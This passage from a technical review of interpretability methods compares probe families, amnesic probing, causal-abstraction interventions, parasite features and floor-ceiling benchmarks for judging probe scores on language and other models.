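The conclusion depends on which changes of coordinates must leave the probe family the same. If every smooth, invertible change had to, only constants would remain, since replacing x with x + x³ raises the degree of any non-constant polynomial. If only reordering the neurons had to, many other families would qualify. Some layers have special coordinates. Inside a transformer's MLP, a non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, so a probe that reads a single neuron can be meaningful. Nanda found the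 right labels for Othello-GPT by inspecting individual neurons, although the symmetry requirement would exclude single-neuron probes as a family.

The requirement that probes form a linear space also excludes more than it seems to. The first layer of an MLP probe with ten hidden units takes weighted sums and adds constants, so it can absorb any affine change of coordinates, and each such probe has a fixed number of weights. These probes fail only because the sum of two of them may need twenty hidden units. Rank-1 quadratic probes fail in the same way, since x₁² + x₂² is a sum of two products and cannot be written as one. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer a rank-1 quadratic to a small MLP.

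There may be practical reasons to derive probes from symmetry. Lee and Kondor retrained several probes after each of 20 random changes of coordinates on Pythia's activations. The rank-1 probes averaged an AUROC of 0.985 with almost no variation, while MLPs with a similar number of parameters averaged 0.848 and varied widely. The MLP family is closed under these changes, meaning it can express the same functions in all these coordinates, so the variation must have come from training. Closure therefore doesn't guarantee that training will find an equivalent probe. Even for linear probes, the usual penalty on large weights depends on the coordinates.

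### Choosing the degree

The theorem also does not specify the degree, and no single degree suits every property. For every N from 2 to 8, Lee and Kondor placed 2N points around a circle and gave neighbouring points opposite labels. They found that polynomials of degree N classified new points almost perfectly, while those of degree N − 1 did no better than chance. By the same rule, a probe on a ring of twelve months would need degree 6 to tell odd-numbered months from even-numbered ones.

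The degree derived from symmetry depends on the task, not on the layer. In the test on Pythia, the polynomials received only the scores of probes for three simple statements, so they could not use any combination that the network had computed. A probe on the full activations can need a lower degree once a layer has combined the features. A polynomial of sufficiently high degree will also fit almost any training set, so the choice of degree still needs a check, such as a control task or a measure of usable information.

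Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, let the difficulty of the input decide. Their probe for harmful requests begins with an ordinary linear probe and adds terms of higher degree:

w₀ + w·z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ(uₖᵣ·z)ᵏ,

where z is the average activation over the prompt's tokens, k runs from 2 to the maximum degree, and r counts the terms of each degree. They train one degree at a time and freeze the earlier terms, so the linear probe inside the polynomial performs exactly as it would alone. In use, the probe stops as soon as its prediction is confident. Most requests are easy, so the average cost is only slightly higher than that of a linear probe.

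Oldfield and colleagues report accuracy gains on WildGuardMix, a dataset with about 87,000 training prompts. The gains are up to 10% over linear probes for particular kinds of harmful request on some models, and up to 6% over MLPs of the same size. They also value being able to trace a decision to combinations of neurons. In Lee and Kondor's framework, those combinations have meaning only relative to a choice of coordinates, even when the probe's score doesn't depend on that choice.

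*WAQS* (2026) treats linear and quadratic probes as two ends of a scale, with a penalty that determines how much the quadratic part contributes. It also limits the rank of the quadratic part's matrix to values such as 4, 8 or 16, since a full matrix for 4,096 activations would have more than 16.7 million entries.

Other researchers choose a quadratic form because the property they are probing for is a relation between two things. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) probes whether two parts of an image belong to the same object. The answer cannot depend on which part comes first, so the probe uses a symmetric matrix W in xᵀWy + b. This symmetry comes from the property, not from the network's coordinates. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) studies models that learn facts about families.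 Some have the "reversal curse", the failure to infer "B is A" after learning "A is B". In a model without the curse, a bilinear probe became much more accurate in the middle layers.

Quadratic terms do not capture everything a network computes. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) tried to predict the output of a transformer's MLP blocks from their input. Adding a rank-16 quadratic part to the best linear prediction improved it little in any block, and no more in the blocks that were furthest from linear.

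## The case for testing probes by intervention

Advocates of testing by intervention argue that decoding a property from a representation shows only that the information is there, not that the network uses it. To show that the network uses it, a researcher has to change the representation and find that the output changes as predicted. Li and colleagues provided evidence of this kind by editing Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board. These advocates consider it secondary whether a probe is linear, polynomial or fitted to a curve.

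The case for testing probes by intervention grew out of doubts about the early probing literature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the studies from 2016 to 2019 as a rich catalogue of the information in activations, and adds that researchers still need to consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of that information.

### Properties that a network stores but does not need

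In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on data in which they knew a particular property was useless for the task. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one training set, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Since tense never varied, it could not help a network choose an answer. They made similar sets with only singular subjects or only singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same networks on ordinary samples of equal size.

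They then probed all the networks on separate sentences in which the property did vary. The table shows probe accuracy for a network that averages its internal states over the sentence. Chance is 50%.

| Property | Ordinary training data (%) | Property held constant (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 |

The probes could not have memorised the answer for each word, because the relevant words in their test sentences did not appear in their training sentences. Much of the information came from word vectors pretrained on a large body of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors, using the full training set, probe accuracy for tense in this type of network fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. They also constructed artificial tasks in which a property varied randomly, independently of the correct answer, and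 networks still encoded it well above chance.

These experiments clearly show that a probe can decode a property the network does not use. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens in a large language model, because tense or number is useful for predicting much of the model's text. For such a model, it is useful to ask whether it relies on the property in a particular task and at a particular layer.

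### Removing a property and watching the output

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tried to answer that question by deleting a property from the representations. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property.
2. Remove from every representation the directions that the classifier reads, so that it gives the same output for all inputs.
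3. Train a new classifier on what remains and repeat, until no classifier beats the most common label by more than one percentage point.
4. Pass the cleaned representations to the rest of the network and measure how much its output changes.

Deleting directions can damage a network regardless of what those directions encode, so the researchers also deleted equal numbers of random directions for comparison. They applied the method to the final layer of BERT, which learns by predicting hidden words. In the first experiment the words were visible, and BERT reproduced about 94% of them before the researchers deleted any directions.

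| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed parts of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad parts of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
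| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The probes for phrase boundaries were far more accurate than the 59% that comes from always guessing the more common answer, yet removing information about the boundaries did not reduce the model's accuracy. Removing information about broad parts of speech lowered the model's accuracy by 32 points. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, although six is too few to estimate a correlation well.

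The results for dependency labels are much harder to interpret. The deletion removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's representations, and removing as many at random was nearly as destructive. Elazar and colleagues also gave the network the correct labels as extra input and retrained its output layer. Accuracy returned to at least 92.7% for every property except dependency labels, where it reached only 73.8%, so the deletion had evidently removed other information too.

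The finding about phrase boundaries also depends on the task. When the words were hidden, as they are in BERT's training, BERT's accuracy was 57.7%. Removing information about the ends of phrases reduced this to 56.2%, while removing random directions reduced it to 57.3%. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries slightly when it has to guess a word. It may also use them in earlier layers, as Elazar and colleagues suggest.

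The method has two further limits for curved representations. Like Steier's subtraction, it removes only what a linear method can find, so a network that reads a property non-linearly could keep using that property. When a concept does lie in a flat subspace, as a ring of months does, the method deletes the whole plane. A drop in performance would then show that the network relies on information about the month, but not that the order of the months around the ring matters.

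### Three criteria for representing a property

Machine-learning researchers often call any internal activation a representation. Philosophers of cognitive science use the word more strictly, for an internal state that helps explain what a system does. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for this stricter sense:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
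- Use: the network uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations can be wrong about the property for a particular input.

The third criterion is meant to explain errors. Suppose BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if an internal state can represent a noun as a verb.

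Each criterion has its own test. To test for information, the researcher looks for a probe whose average error on new inputs is below a chosen threshold. To test for use, the researcher changes the activation so that probes for the property become less certain, while probes for other properties give nearly the same predictions. If the output gets worse, the network was using the information. To test for misrepresentation, the researcher changes the activation so that the probes' predictions move towards the correct label, again leaving other properties alone. If BERT then rates the sentence about waltzes as more likely to be grammatical, the explanation passes the test.

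The requirement that an intervention leave other properties unchanged guards against false positives. In "The man with the children … at us", for example, the network has to predict either "waves" or "wave". An intervention that removes the number of each noun might also damage the network's representation of which noun is the subject. The verb prediction would then become less certain because of that damage, and the researcher could wrongly attribute the change to the loss of number information.

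Testing use in this way still leaves the problem of choosing a probe. Nobody knows in advance how the later layers decode a property, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them. An intervention must affect every accurate probe that might plausibly decode the property as the later layers do. If those layers are linear, for example, only linear probes qualify. Which probes are plausible in general remains an open problem. Harding suggests training several and treating them as a sample, and accepts that representation is then a matter of degree.

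### Swapping one variable of an algorithm

Deleting information from a network can show that the network needs it. Causal abstraction is a stronger test because the researcher must predict exactly what the network will do after a change. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm that might describe the network, changes a variable in the algorithm, makes the corresponding change in the network, and checks whether the two outputs agree.

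Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, illustrate this with a task introduced by Geiger and colleagues. The input has four items, and the correct answer is

(x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄).

The answer is "true" when both pairs match or neither does. One possible algorithm computes whether the left pair matches (v₁) and whether the right pair matches (v₂), then compares v₁ with v₂.

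For example, the base input could be P, P, Q, R and the source input P, Q, R, R. In the base input, the left pair matches and the right pair does not, so the answer is "false". In the source input, the left pair does not match. If the algorithm runs on the base input but takes v₁ from the source, neither pair counts as matching, and the answer becomes "true".

An interchange intervention makes the same swap inside the network. The researcher runs both inputs up to a chosen layer and uses an alignment map φ to convert each representation to new coordinates, in which one block stands for v₁. The researcher then replaces that block in the base with the block from the source, applies the inverse map φ⁻¹ and runs the rest of the network. If φ is right, the network should now answer "true". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps, over many pairs of inputs, after which the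 network's answer matches the algorithm's.

Since the right φ isn't known beforehand, distributed alignment search, developed by Geiger and colleagues, learns one. Training adjusts φ step by step to make the swaps produce the predicted answers, while the network's weights stay fixed. In the original method, φ is a rotation, so the method assumes that each variable occupies a flat subspace.

An alignment map, like a probe, is thus a trained function that might perform some of the computation itself. Sutter and colleagues tested this on a small three-layer network that solved the equality task almost perfectly. With rotations, interchange accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which suggested that v₁ and v₂ were harder to manipulate there. With a flexible non-linear map, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. It was also close to perfect for a different algorithm, which computes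 only the left equality as a separate step. The flexible map therefore could not show where the network computed the variables or which of the two algorithms it followed.

### Any network can match any algorithm

The same researchers prove that this is a general problem. If φ can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets five conditions:

- There are countably many possible inputs, as there are for text.
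- Every layer gives different inputs different representations.
- At every layer, some representation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the result holds because an unrestricted φ can work as a lookup table. Each input has its own representation, so φ can identify the input and assign any values to the algorithm's variables. After a swap, the new combination of blocks need not correspond to any real input, so the inverse map can send it to any representation that produces the required output. The swaps succeed because the answers are stored in φ, even if the network never computed v₁.

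A perfect map could exist in theory and still be impossible to learn, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm's one variable recorded the order of the two names. Only models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task.

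With a non-linear map, interchange accuracy reached 100% on models of every size with random weights. These models could not do the task, so they did not meet the theorem's last condition. In the largest model, an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect accuracy throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task at about step 3,000. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained model. Random networks are a familiar baseline for ordinary probes, and these results show that a successful intervention can have the same weakness as a successful probe.

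The researchers call the resulting choice between linear and unrestricted maps the non-linear representation dilemma. A linear map may miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly, but an unrestricted map will find any variable, including ones the network doesn't have. Pimentel and colleagues had made a similar point about probes in *Pareto Probing*, arguing that it is easy to game any method that ignores the trade-off between accuracy and complexity.

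A further experiment makes this result less damaging. When the training and test sentences used different names, the learned map failed on the test sentences. Its perfect scores therefore depended on names it had been trained on, as one would expect if it worked much like a lookup table.

### The dispute over interpretability illusions

Allowing only linear maps, the obvious response, may not be enough, because researchers were already arguing about whether those were safe. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, recount a dispute that began when Makelov, Lange and colleagues described "interpretability illusions" in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2024).

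Suppose a layer has two activations, h₁ and h₂. The first, h₁, is +1 or −1 depending on some feature of the input, but later layers ignore it. Changing h₂ would change the output, but h₂ is 0 for every real input. Suppose the base representation is (−1, 0) and the source representation is (1, 0). Replacing the base's h₁ with the source's doesn't change the output, because later layers ignore h₁. Replacing h₂ doesn't change it either, because h₂ is 0 in both.

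Now suppose the researcher swaps the component along the diagonal between the two axes. The source differs from the base by (2, 0), and the part of this difference along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding it to the base gives (0, 1). The second activation is now 1, so the output changes. The diagonal looks like the direction in which the network stores and uses the feature, although the network does not use the feature on real inputs.

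Makelov and colleagues argued that such findings are unfaithful because they exploit the network's null space, the directions that later layers ignore. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that a real feature can also lie partly in the null space. In the two-activation layer, an earlier part of the network might write a feature along the diagonal, giving (−1, −1) for some inputs and (1, 1) for others. If later layers read only h₂, they ignore the feature's h₁ component, but the diagonal still describes the feature correctly.

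Wu and colleagues' reply is a persuasive objection to using the null space as the test, but the original example is still a problem. The two cases differ in whether h₂ varies with the feature on ordinary inputs, which a researcher can check directly.

### A neuron that does nothing

Sutter and colleagues extend the illusion to pairs of unrelated concepts. They consider a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, so that "The key" leads to "is" and "The keys" leads to "are". They then imagine a copy of this model with one extra neuron, which is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the copy gives the same outputs as the original on every input.

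A researcher now tests an absurd algorithm in which the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural. The algorithm predicts "is" after "The man next to the counter" and "are" after "The woman next to the counter". No competent model follows this rule, but an alignment map can make the copy appear to follow it just by combining the gender neuron with the direction that controls the verb.

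For any invertible linear map and a swap of one coordinate, the new representation is

h_new = h_base + [r · (h_source − h_base)] w,

where r is the direction that the map reads, w is the direction that it writes to, and r · w = 1. Let the first activation be gender and the second be verb number, with −1 for singular and +1 for plural. The man is (−1, −1) and the woman is (1, −1). If r is (1, 0) and w is (1, 1), swapping the woman's value into the man's sentence gives

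(−1, −1) + 2 × (1, 1) = (1, 1),

and the model predicts a plural verb. The map has read gender and written number. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature, because it feeds on two directions that the network does not connect.

A rotation has less freedom because w must equal r. In this example, it can move the verb's value from −1 only as far as 0, the boundary between singular and plural. It would succeed if the value started closer to zero.

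Real models do not contain a neuron added for the purpose, but they may have directions that serve equally well. Sutter and colleagues prove that two directions are enough, provided that they are not parallel. A discriminative direction separates inputs with a feature from those without it, and a steering direction changes the output. Let a be the distance that a swap moves the representation along the steering direction for each unit of difference along the discriminative one. The map must satisfy two conditions:

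- Swapping between inputs of the same class must leave the output alone. If such inputs differ by at most s, and every representation is at least g from the point at which the output changes, it is enough that a × s < g.
- Swapping between classes must change the output. If representations in different classes differ by more than 2δ, lie at most m from the centre along the steering direction, and must pass a threshold t on the other side, it is enough that a × 2δ ≥ m + t.

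A suitable a exists whenever (m + t)/2δ < g/s. This is easy to satisfy when the classes are tight and well separated, because s is then small and δ is large. None of these quantities depends on whether the network itself connects the feature with the output. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar result for rotations, which cannot amplify a difference and therefore need much wider separation between the classes.

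### Gender and verbs, and carrying the one

They then looked for parasite features in trained models. Their maps rotated all the activations and then applied a general linear map to only two of the resulting coordinates, which made them slightly more flexible than a plain rotation.

The first task tested the absurd rule that gender controls the verb. Pythia-1b, a model with about a billion parameters, correctly makes verbs agree with their subjects, but a map trained on 400 sentence pairs made gender appear to control the verb in pairs it had not seen. The researchers repeated the test on two other models. In Qwen2-1.5b, swaps using the map at the best layer made the target verb form about 17 times more likely relative to the other form, compared with about 8 times for a plain rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the plain rotation did slightly better than the map, at about 13 times against 12. The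 rotation may have found a parasite feature in that model too, though Sutter and colleagues leave the question open.

The second task is more worrying than the rule about gender, which nobody would propose as an explanation of a language model, because its variable had been proposed in a published benchmark as a plausible part of real computation. When people add 27 and 64, they add 7 and 4, write 1 and carry 1 to the tens. The hypothesis was that Llama 3.1 8B also has a carry variable. If it does, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the carry from 18 + 11, which is 0, should change the answer from 91 to 81.

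Earlier attempts with rotations had failed to find the carry, although the model answered over 99% of the problems correctly. The slightly more flexible map reached an accuracy of at least 96.6% on new problems. Three further tests suggested that this map had not found the carry either, even though it met the usual standard of causal abstraction.

The researchers first moved representations to points throughout the two-dimensional plane found using the map and recorded how the answer changed. Problems with a carry differed from those without one along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the perpendicular diagonal. The representations of the original problems all lay in a region where the answer did not change. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, by contrast, the representation of each sentence already lay in the region that produced its verb form.

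Deleting the plane lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random planes left it at 99.1% on average. If the model had depended on the plane to carry digits, the drop should have been much larger. This test is not conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing component.

Finally, they trained maps to make the same carry variable change the answer by any number from 1 to 9. Carrying has no such effect in arithmetic, but every map again reached at least 96.6%. This is the most convincing of the three tests. If a method can make the carry change an answer by 7 as easily as by 10, its success with 10 is very weak evidence that the model carries in this way. The model might still represent the carry elsewhere, perhaps non-linearly.

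### Remedies

Sutter and colleagues recommended in 2025 that researchers decide case by case how flexible the alignment map φ should be. A researcher with good reason to believe that a variable is stored linearly can restrict φ to linear functions. Otherwise, the researcher has to compare maps of different complexity. In their experiments, results from linear maps followed the language model's ability on the naming task more closely than results from non-linear maps did. They were inclined to see this as support for linear representations, but admitted they could not justify this intuition formally.

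A restricted map can miss representations with complicated geometry. For example, a strict rule in favour of rotations would have missed the magnitude code that Csordás and colleagues found in small recurrent networks. The restriction also does not remove the risk of parasite features, because the theorem has a version for rotations.

Testing on new data detects maps that have memorised their training examples, as the failure on unseen names showed, but it is much less effective at detecting parasite features. In another experiment, Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained a map so that the topic of a review, food or entertainment, controlled whether Llama 3.1 8B labelled it positive or negative. On reviews with nouns and adjectives not used in training, swapping the topic still made the target label 37 times more likely relative to the other label. The topic and sentiment directions both exist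 in the model and apply to new sentences, so a map that connects them will generalise.

Nonsense algorithms are a better check against this failure, and they play the same role for alignment maps that Hewitt and Liang's random tags play for probes. Before accepting a carry variable, for example, researchers can test whether the same type of map finds one that adds 7. They can also check whether the directions vary together on ordinary inputs and whether the model performs worse without them. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues still encourage more expressive maps where simple ones fail, but only with checks of this kind.

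Probes remain useful for finding layers and properties worth testing, because they can be trained on stored activations without running the network again. Training an alignment map for carrying, by contrast, took 95 minutes for a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and the researcher must already have an algorithm in mind. Harding says that interventions guided by probes take few resources and can help in the search for causal abstractions. Nanda and colleagues probed Othello-GPT first and edited its activations afterwards. But editing along a probe's direction can mislead, since that direction might happen to steer an unrelated output. The evidence from such an edit is strongest when the researcher has predicted the exact new output and has shown that equally flexible edits cannot produce arbitrary outputs.

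## What a high probe score leaves open

A probe may score well for reasons other than what the network learned, even if it has not memorised its training examples. The property may be so easy to predict from the input that a predictor with no access to the network would do almost as well. Or the layer may contain so many varied features that a linear probe could read nearly any property from it, as it could from a network with random weights. Two papers from October 2026 propose ways to rule out these explanations.

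### Floor, ceiling and headroom

*How High Is 0.6?* places each probe score between two reference points. The researcher first chooses a restricted part of the input, called O, which a predictor could use without doing the computation that the network supposedly does. The floor is the best R² that any predictor could reach from O alone. The ceiling is the best R² that any predictor could reach from the full input, I. For a property T,

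floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T),

where Var(T | O) is the variance that remains in T for an observer who knows O. The gap between floor and ceiling is the headroom, and the normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

(R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A raw score of 0.6 covers half the headroom between a floor of 0.2 and a ceiling of 1, but none of it if the floor is 0.6. A probe can score below the floor, but its score is evidence of something beyond O only if it exceeds the floor. No probe can score above the ceiling, because the network computes its representation from I, and by the data-processing inequality no probe on that representation can do better than the best predictor from I.

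One of the paper's applications is to scGPT, a network trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells. The measurements are counts of molecules, and a gene's counts differ between cells for two reasons. Detection is partly a matter of chance, especially when the sequencing is shallow, and the cells also differ biologically. The probe's target combines both sources of variation:

T = log Σ 1 / (1/dᵢ + b),

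where dᵢ is the sequencing depth for cell i and b is the gene's biological variation. The depths are known, but b has to come from the counts. The floor therefore uses the depths alone, and the ceiling uses the depths and the counts. To stop the ceiling's predictor from simply recomputing the target, the paper estimates b from one half of the cells and takes all the inputs from the other half.

| Dataset | Floor | Ceiling | Probe R² | Share of headroom |
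|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10k human | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| 20k donors | 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 40k lung | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| 40k breast | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.28 |

On the first dataset, the share of the headroom is (0.81 − 0.60)/(0.97 − 0.60), or 0.57. On the second, it is (0.57 − 0.13)/(0.97 − 0.13), or 0.52. Both results are a little over half the headroom, even though the raw scores of 0.81 and 0.57 look like a strong result and a moderate one. Most of the difference between the raw scores comes from how much can be predicted from the depths alone in each dataset.

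Outside a simulation, nobody can calculate the two reference points exactly. The paper estimates them by training linear models, small neural networks and decision trees on O and on I, then testing the best one on new data. In two simulated settings, these estimates were close to the exact values. When they are wrong, they tend to be too low, because a better predictor might exist. If either estimate is too low, the probe's share of the headroom looks larger than it is.

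### How headroom disappears

Suppose the target depends on O and on a hidden quantity Z, and the rest of the input, X, contains evidence about Z. Headroom can then vanish in two ways:

- Weak target sensitivity: the target barely depends on Z, so O is enough to predict it and the floor rises to the ceiling. If T changes by at most L(O) for each unit of Z, the headroom is at most E[L(O)² Var(Z | O)] / Var(T).
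- Weak identification: X reveals little about Z, so even the full input leaves the target uncertain and the ceiling falls to the floor. If T changes by at most M over all values of Z, the headroom is at most M² MI(X; Z | O) / (2 Var(T)). Here MI is the information that X adds about Z, measured in nats (about 1.44 bits each).

Shallow sequencing causes both problems. In the paper's simulated genes, the chance variation 1/dᵢ is typically about 0.001, while b can be as high as 0.05. Keeping only 1% of the counts raises the chance variation to about 0.1, which obscures b in the target, and leaves very few counts from which to estimate b. When the two effects were varied separately, either was enough to remove the headroom.

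The paper's main experiment, for which both reference points can be calculated exactly, shows why they matter when comparing scores across datasets. Small transformers were trained to combine the results of 32 studies into one estimate. More precise studies should count for more, but the right weights also depend on how much the true effect varies from study to study, which the model has to infer. A probe for the logarithm of the total weight reached an R² of 0.64 on familiar data and 0.40 on noisier data. Its share of the headroom rose slightly, from 78% to 82%, because the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 while the floor rose only from 0.01 to 0.09. Under conditional probing, which has a baseline but no ceiling, the representation would have appeared about half as informative on the noisier data.

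The largest model's own estimates were worse on the noisier data, where its squared error was 2.08 times that of an ideal estimator, compared with 1.03 times on familiar data. Part of this increase was unavoidable, because the ideal estimator has access to the hidden variation and the model doesn't. A stable share of the headroom means only that a probe can recover the information as well as before, and the model may have become worse at using it.

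### Four published probes against their own inputs

The paper applies the same test to four well-known claims about language models. It computes each floor from a simple description of the input, without any language model. For text, the description consists of counts of short runs of letters or words.

The ceiling is harder to set because predicting a city's location from its name takes knowledge that the probe's training data cannot supply. The paper therefore sets it to 1, which can only lower a positive share. The floors are probably too low, which raises the share, so the shares are approximate. The table gives R² for places and accuracy for everything else.

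| Probe | Floor | Probe score | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide, Llama-2-70B | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Places in the United States, Llama-2-70B | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Places in New York City, Llama-2-70B | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Othello, black/white/empty, linear | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello, mine/yours/empty, linear | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Truth, from number comparisons to translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
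| Gender of the user, Llama-2-Chat | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.27 |

The first claim, by Gurnee and Tegmark, was that Llama-2 represents where places are. Spelling alone predicts a good deal about location, partly because some inputs name the state, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". For the world and the United States, the probes still close most of the gap between the spelling-only score and a perfect score. For New York City, the spelling-only score has a 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37. The 70-billion-parameter model scores within that interval, and the 7-billion-parameter model scores below it, at 0.22. Because the largest model did best, Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that larger models might form a map of the city. Larger models may instead make better use of the borough names and numbers in the text.

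The claim about dates holds up better for songs, films and books than for news headlines. The floor for songs, films and books is 0.16, and the larger model's probe recovers 86% of the headroom. The floor for headlines is 0.45, and the probes recover 54% of the headroom on the larger model and 21% on the smaller one.

For Othello, the floor is the 80% accuracy achievable from knowing which player placed a disc on each square and how long ago, ignoring every later flip. The linear colour probe's 74% is therefore no evidence that the network tracks flips. With the labels "mine" and "yours", the linear probe recovers 92% of the headroom above the floor, which strongly supports Nanda and colleagues' reading. The paper's own non-linear colour probe reached 89% accuracy, or 45% of the headroom, but it had only about 4,700 training positions per square. Li and colleagues' MLP had an error of 1.7%,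 which would correspond to about 90% of the headroom.

On most datasets of true and false statements, wording alone predicts truth at close to chance. But it is 99% accurate on statements that one number is larger than another, and 97% accurate on statements that one is smaller. High accuracy from a probe trained and tested on these comparisons therefore shows very little. Transfer to a different kind of statement is better evidence. Probes trained on the number comparisons were 97% accurate on Spanish–English translations, where a text predictor trained on the same comparisons was at chance. Probes trained on statements about cities and their negations were 96% and 99% accurate on negated translations, where wording alone was 50% accurate.

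A failure to transfer can also be informative. A text predictor trained on "larger than" statements got every "smaller than" statement wrong, because the cues it had learned pointed to the opposite answer. The probe on the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 was right on only 7% of those statements, which suggests that it had learned much the same cues. A share of headroom would be meaningless here, so the paper compares the raw scores.

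The fourth claim is that Llama-2-Chat forms an internal model of its user. Probes for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status reached accuracies of 94% to 98%, but a classifier that saw only the words of the conversation reached 92% to 98%. Language models had written these conversations while playing users with a given attribute, so the text was meant to reveal the answer. When the paper trained the text classifier on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those by Llama-2-Chat, accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, so some of the cues were specific to the model that wrote the text. Llama-2-Chat may still have a model of its user, but these conversations cannot show that it does. The share is also unstable when the text classifier leaves so little room for improvement. For an education probe with 93% accuracy, it is −1.17.

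### What the choice of floor decides

The assessment of a probe can depend on the choice of floor. For Othello, a description containing only the move number and the square's position gives a floor of 0.62, and the linear colour probe recovers 33% of the headroom above it. The same probe scores well below the floor given by a much richer description that includes who placed each disc.

In other cases the choice of floor hardly matters. The paper also probed TabPFN, a model for tables of data, for the energy of a molecule's highest occupied electron orbital. A floor based only on the molecule's elements and charge was 0.38. Adding measures of the molecule's size, shape and electrical properties raised the floor to 0.39 and lowered the probe's share only from 71% to 69%. The paper recommends choosing the floor before looking at any probe scores and, where no single choice is obvious, reporting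 a series of increasingly rich floors.

The floors for language models also depart from the definition. Letter counts preserve nearly all the information in a short name, so they hardly restrict the input, and an ideal observer with complete knowledge of geography could locate most of the places from them. These floors measure what ordinary predictors can learn from the probe's training set, much as usable information depends on a chosen set of functions. The headroom above them includes facts the model learned in training as well as anything it computes from the input.

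This criterion can't settle the question for the ring of months, because a prompt that contains the word "July" reveals the month completely. The floor and the ceiling are therefore both 1, which leaves no headroom. Comparing floors and ceilings tests whether a network adds something to its input, but not how it arranges the information it has, and that arrangement matters for the other explanation of a high score.

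### Networks that nobody trained

Researchers noticed early on that probes do well on untrained networks. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018), Zhang and Bowman compared recurrent networks trained on several tasks with one that had random weights. They probed each for parts of speech and for a finer set of 1,327 grammatical tags, which describe how a word combines with its neighbours. The random network scored only 3 points below the best trained one on parts of speech and 8 points below on the finer tags.

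When probes were trained on only 1% of the data, those on the best trained network lost 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on the finer tags. Probes on the random network did worse than those on any trained network, and worse even than giving each word its most common tag. Zhang and Bowman suspected that probes on the random network were memorising combinations of neighbouring words. To check, they trained probes to name a nearby word from a network's internal state, and the random network gave better results than any trained one. Voita and Titov later developed a score based on how a probe's results depend on the amount of training data.

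*No Training Required* (Wieting and Kiela, 2019) reports a similar result for whole sentences. Wieting and Kiela combined pretrained word vectors using random weights and trained only a linear classifier on the output. Across ten tasks, including sentiment and paraphrase detection, the trained sentence model InferSent was on average 1.7 points better than the best random method. SkipThought, which had taken about a month to train, was 0.4 points worse than the best random method, although it also used older word vectors. The word vectors were themselves trained, so the result mainly shows how little the sentence models added to them.

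### Why random features are enough

Wieting and Kiela explained their result with a theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965. If a non-linear function spreads points out over many dimensions, a flat boundary is more likely to separate them. The four-point example shows how this works. No linear probe can predict the product of x₁ and x₂ from the two coordinates. Now add one feature, r = max(0, x₁ + x₂), which is 2 at (1, 1) and 0 at the other three points. The linear probe

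2r − x₁ − x₂ − 1

equals the product at all four points. Nothing about r was specific to the task. A feature max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) with random weights would also work, unless one of the weights happened to be exactly zero.

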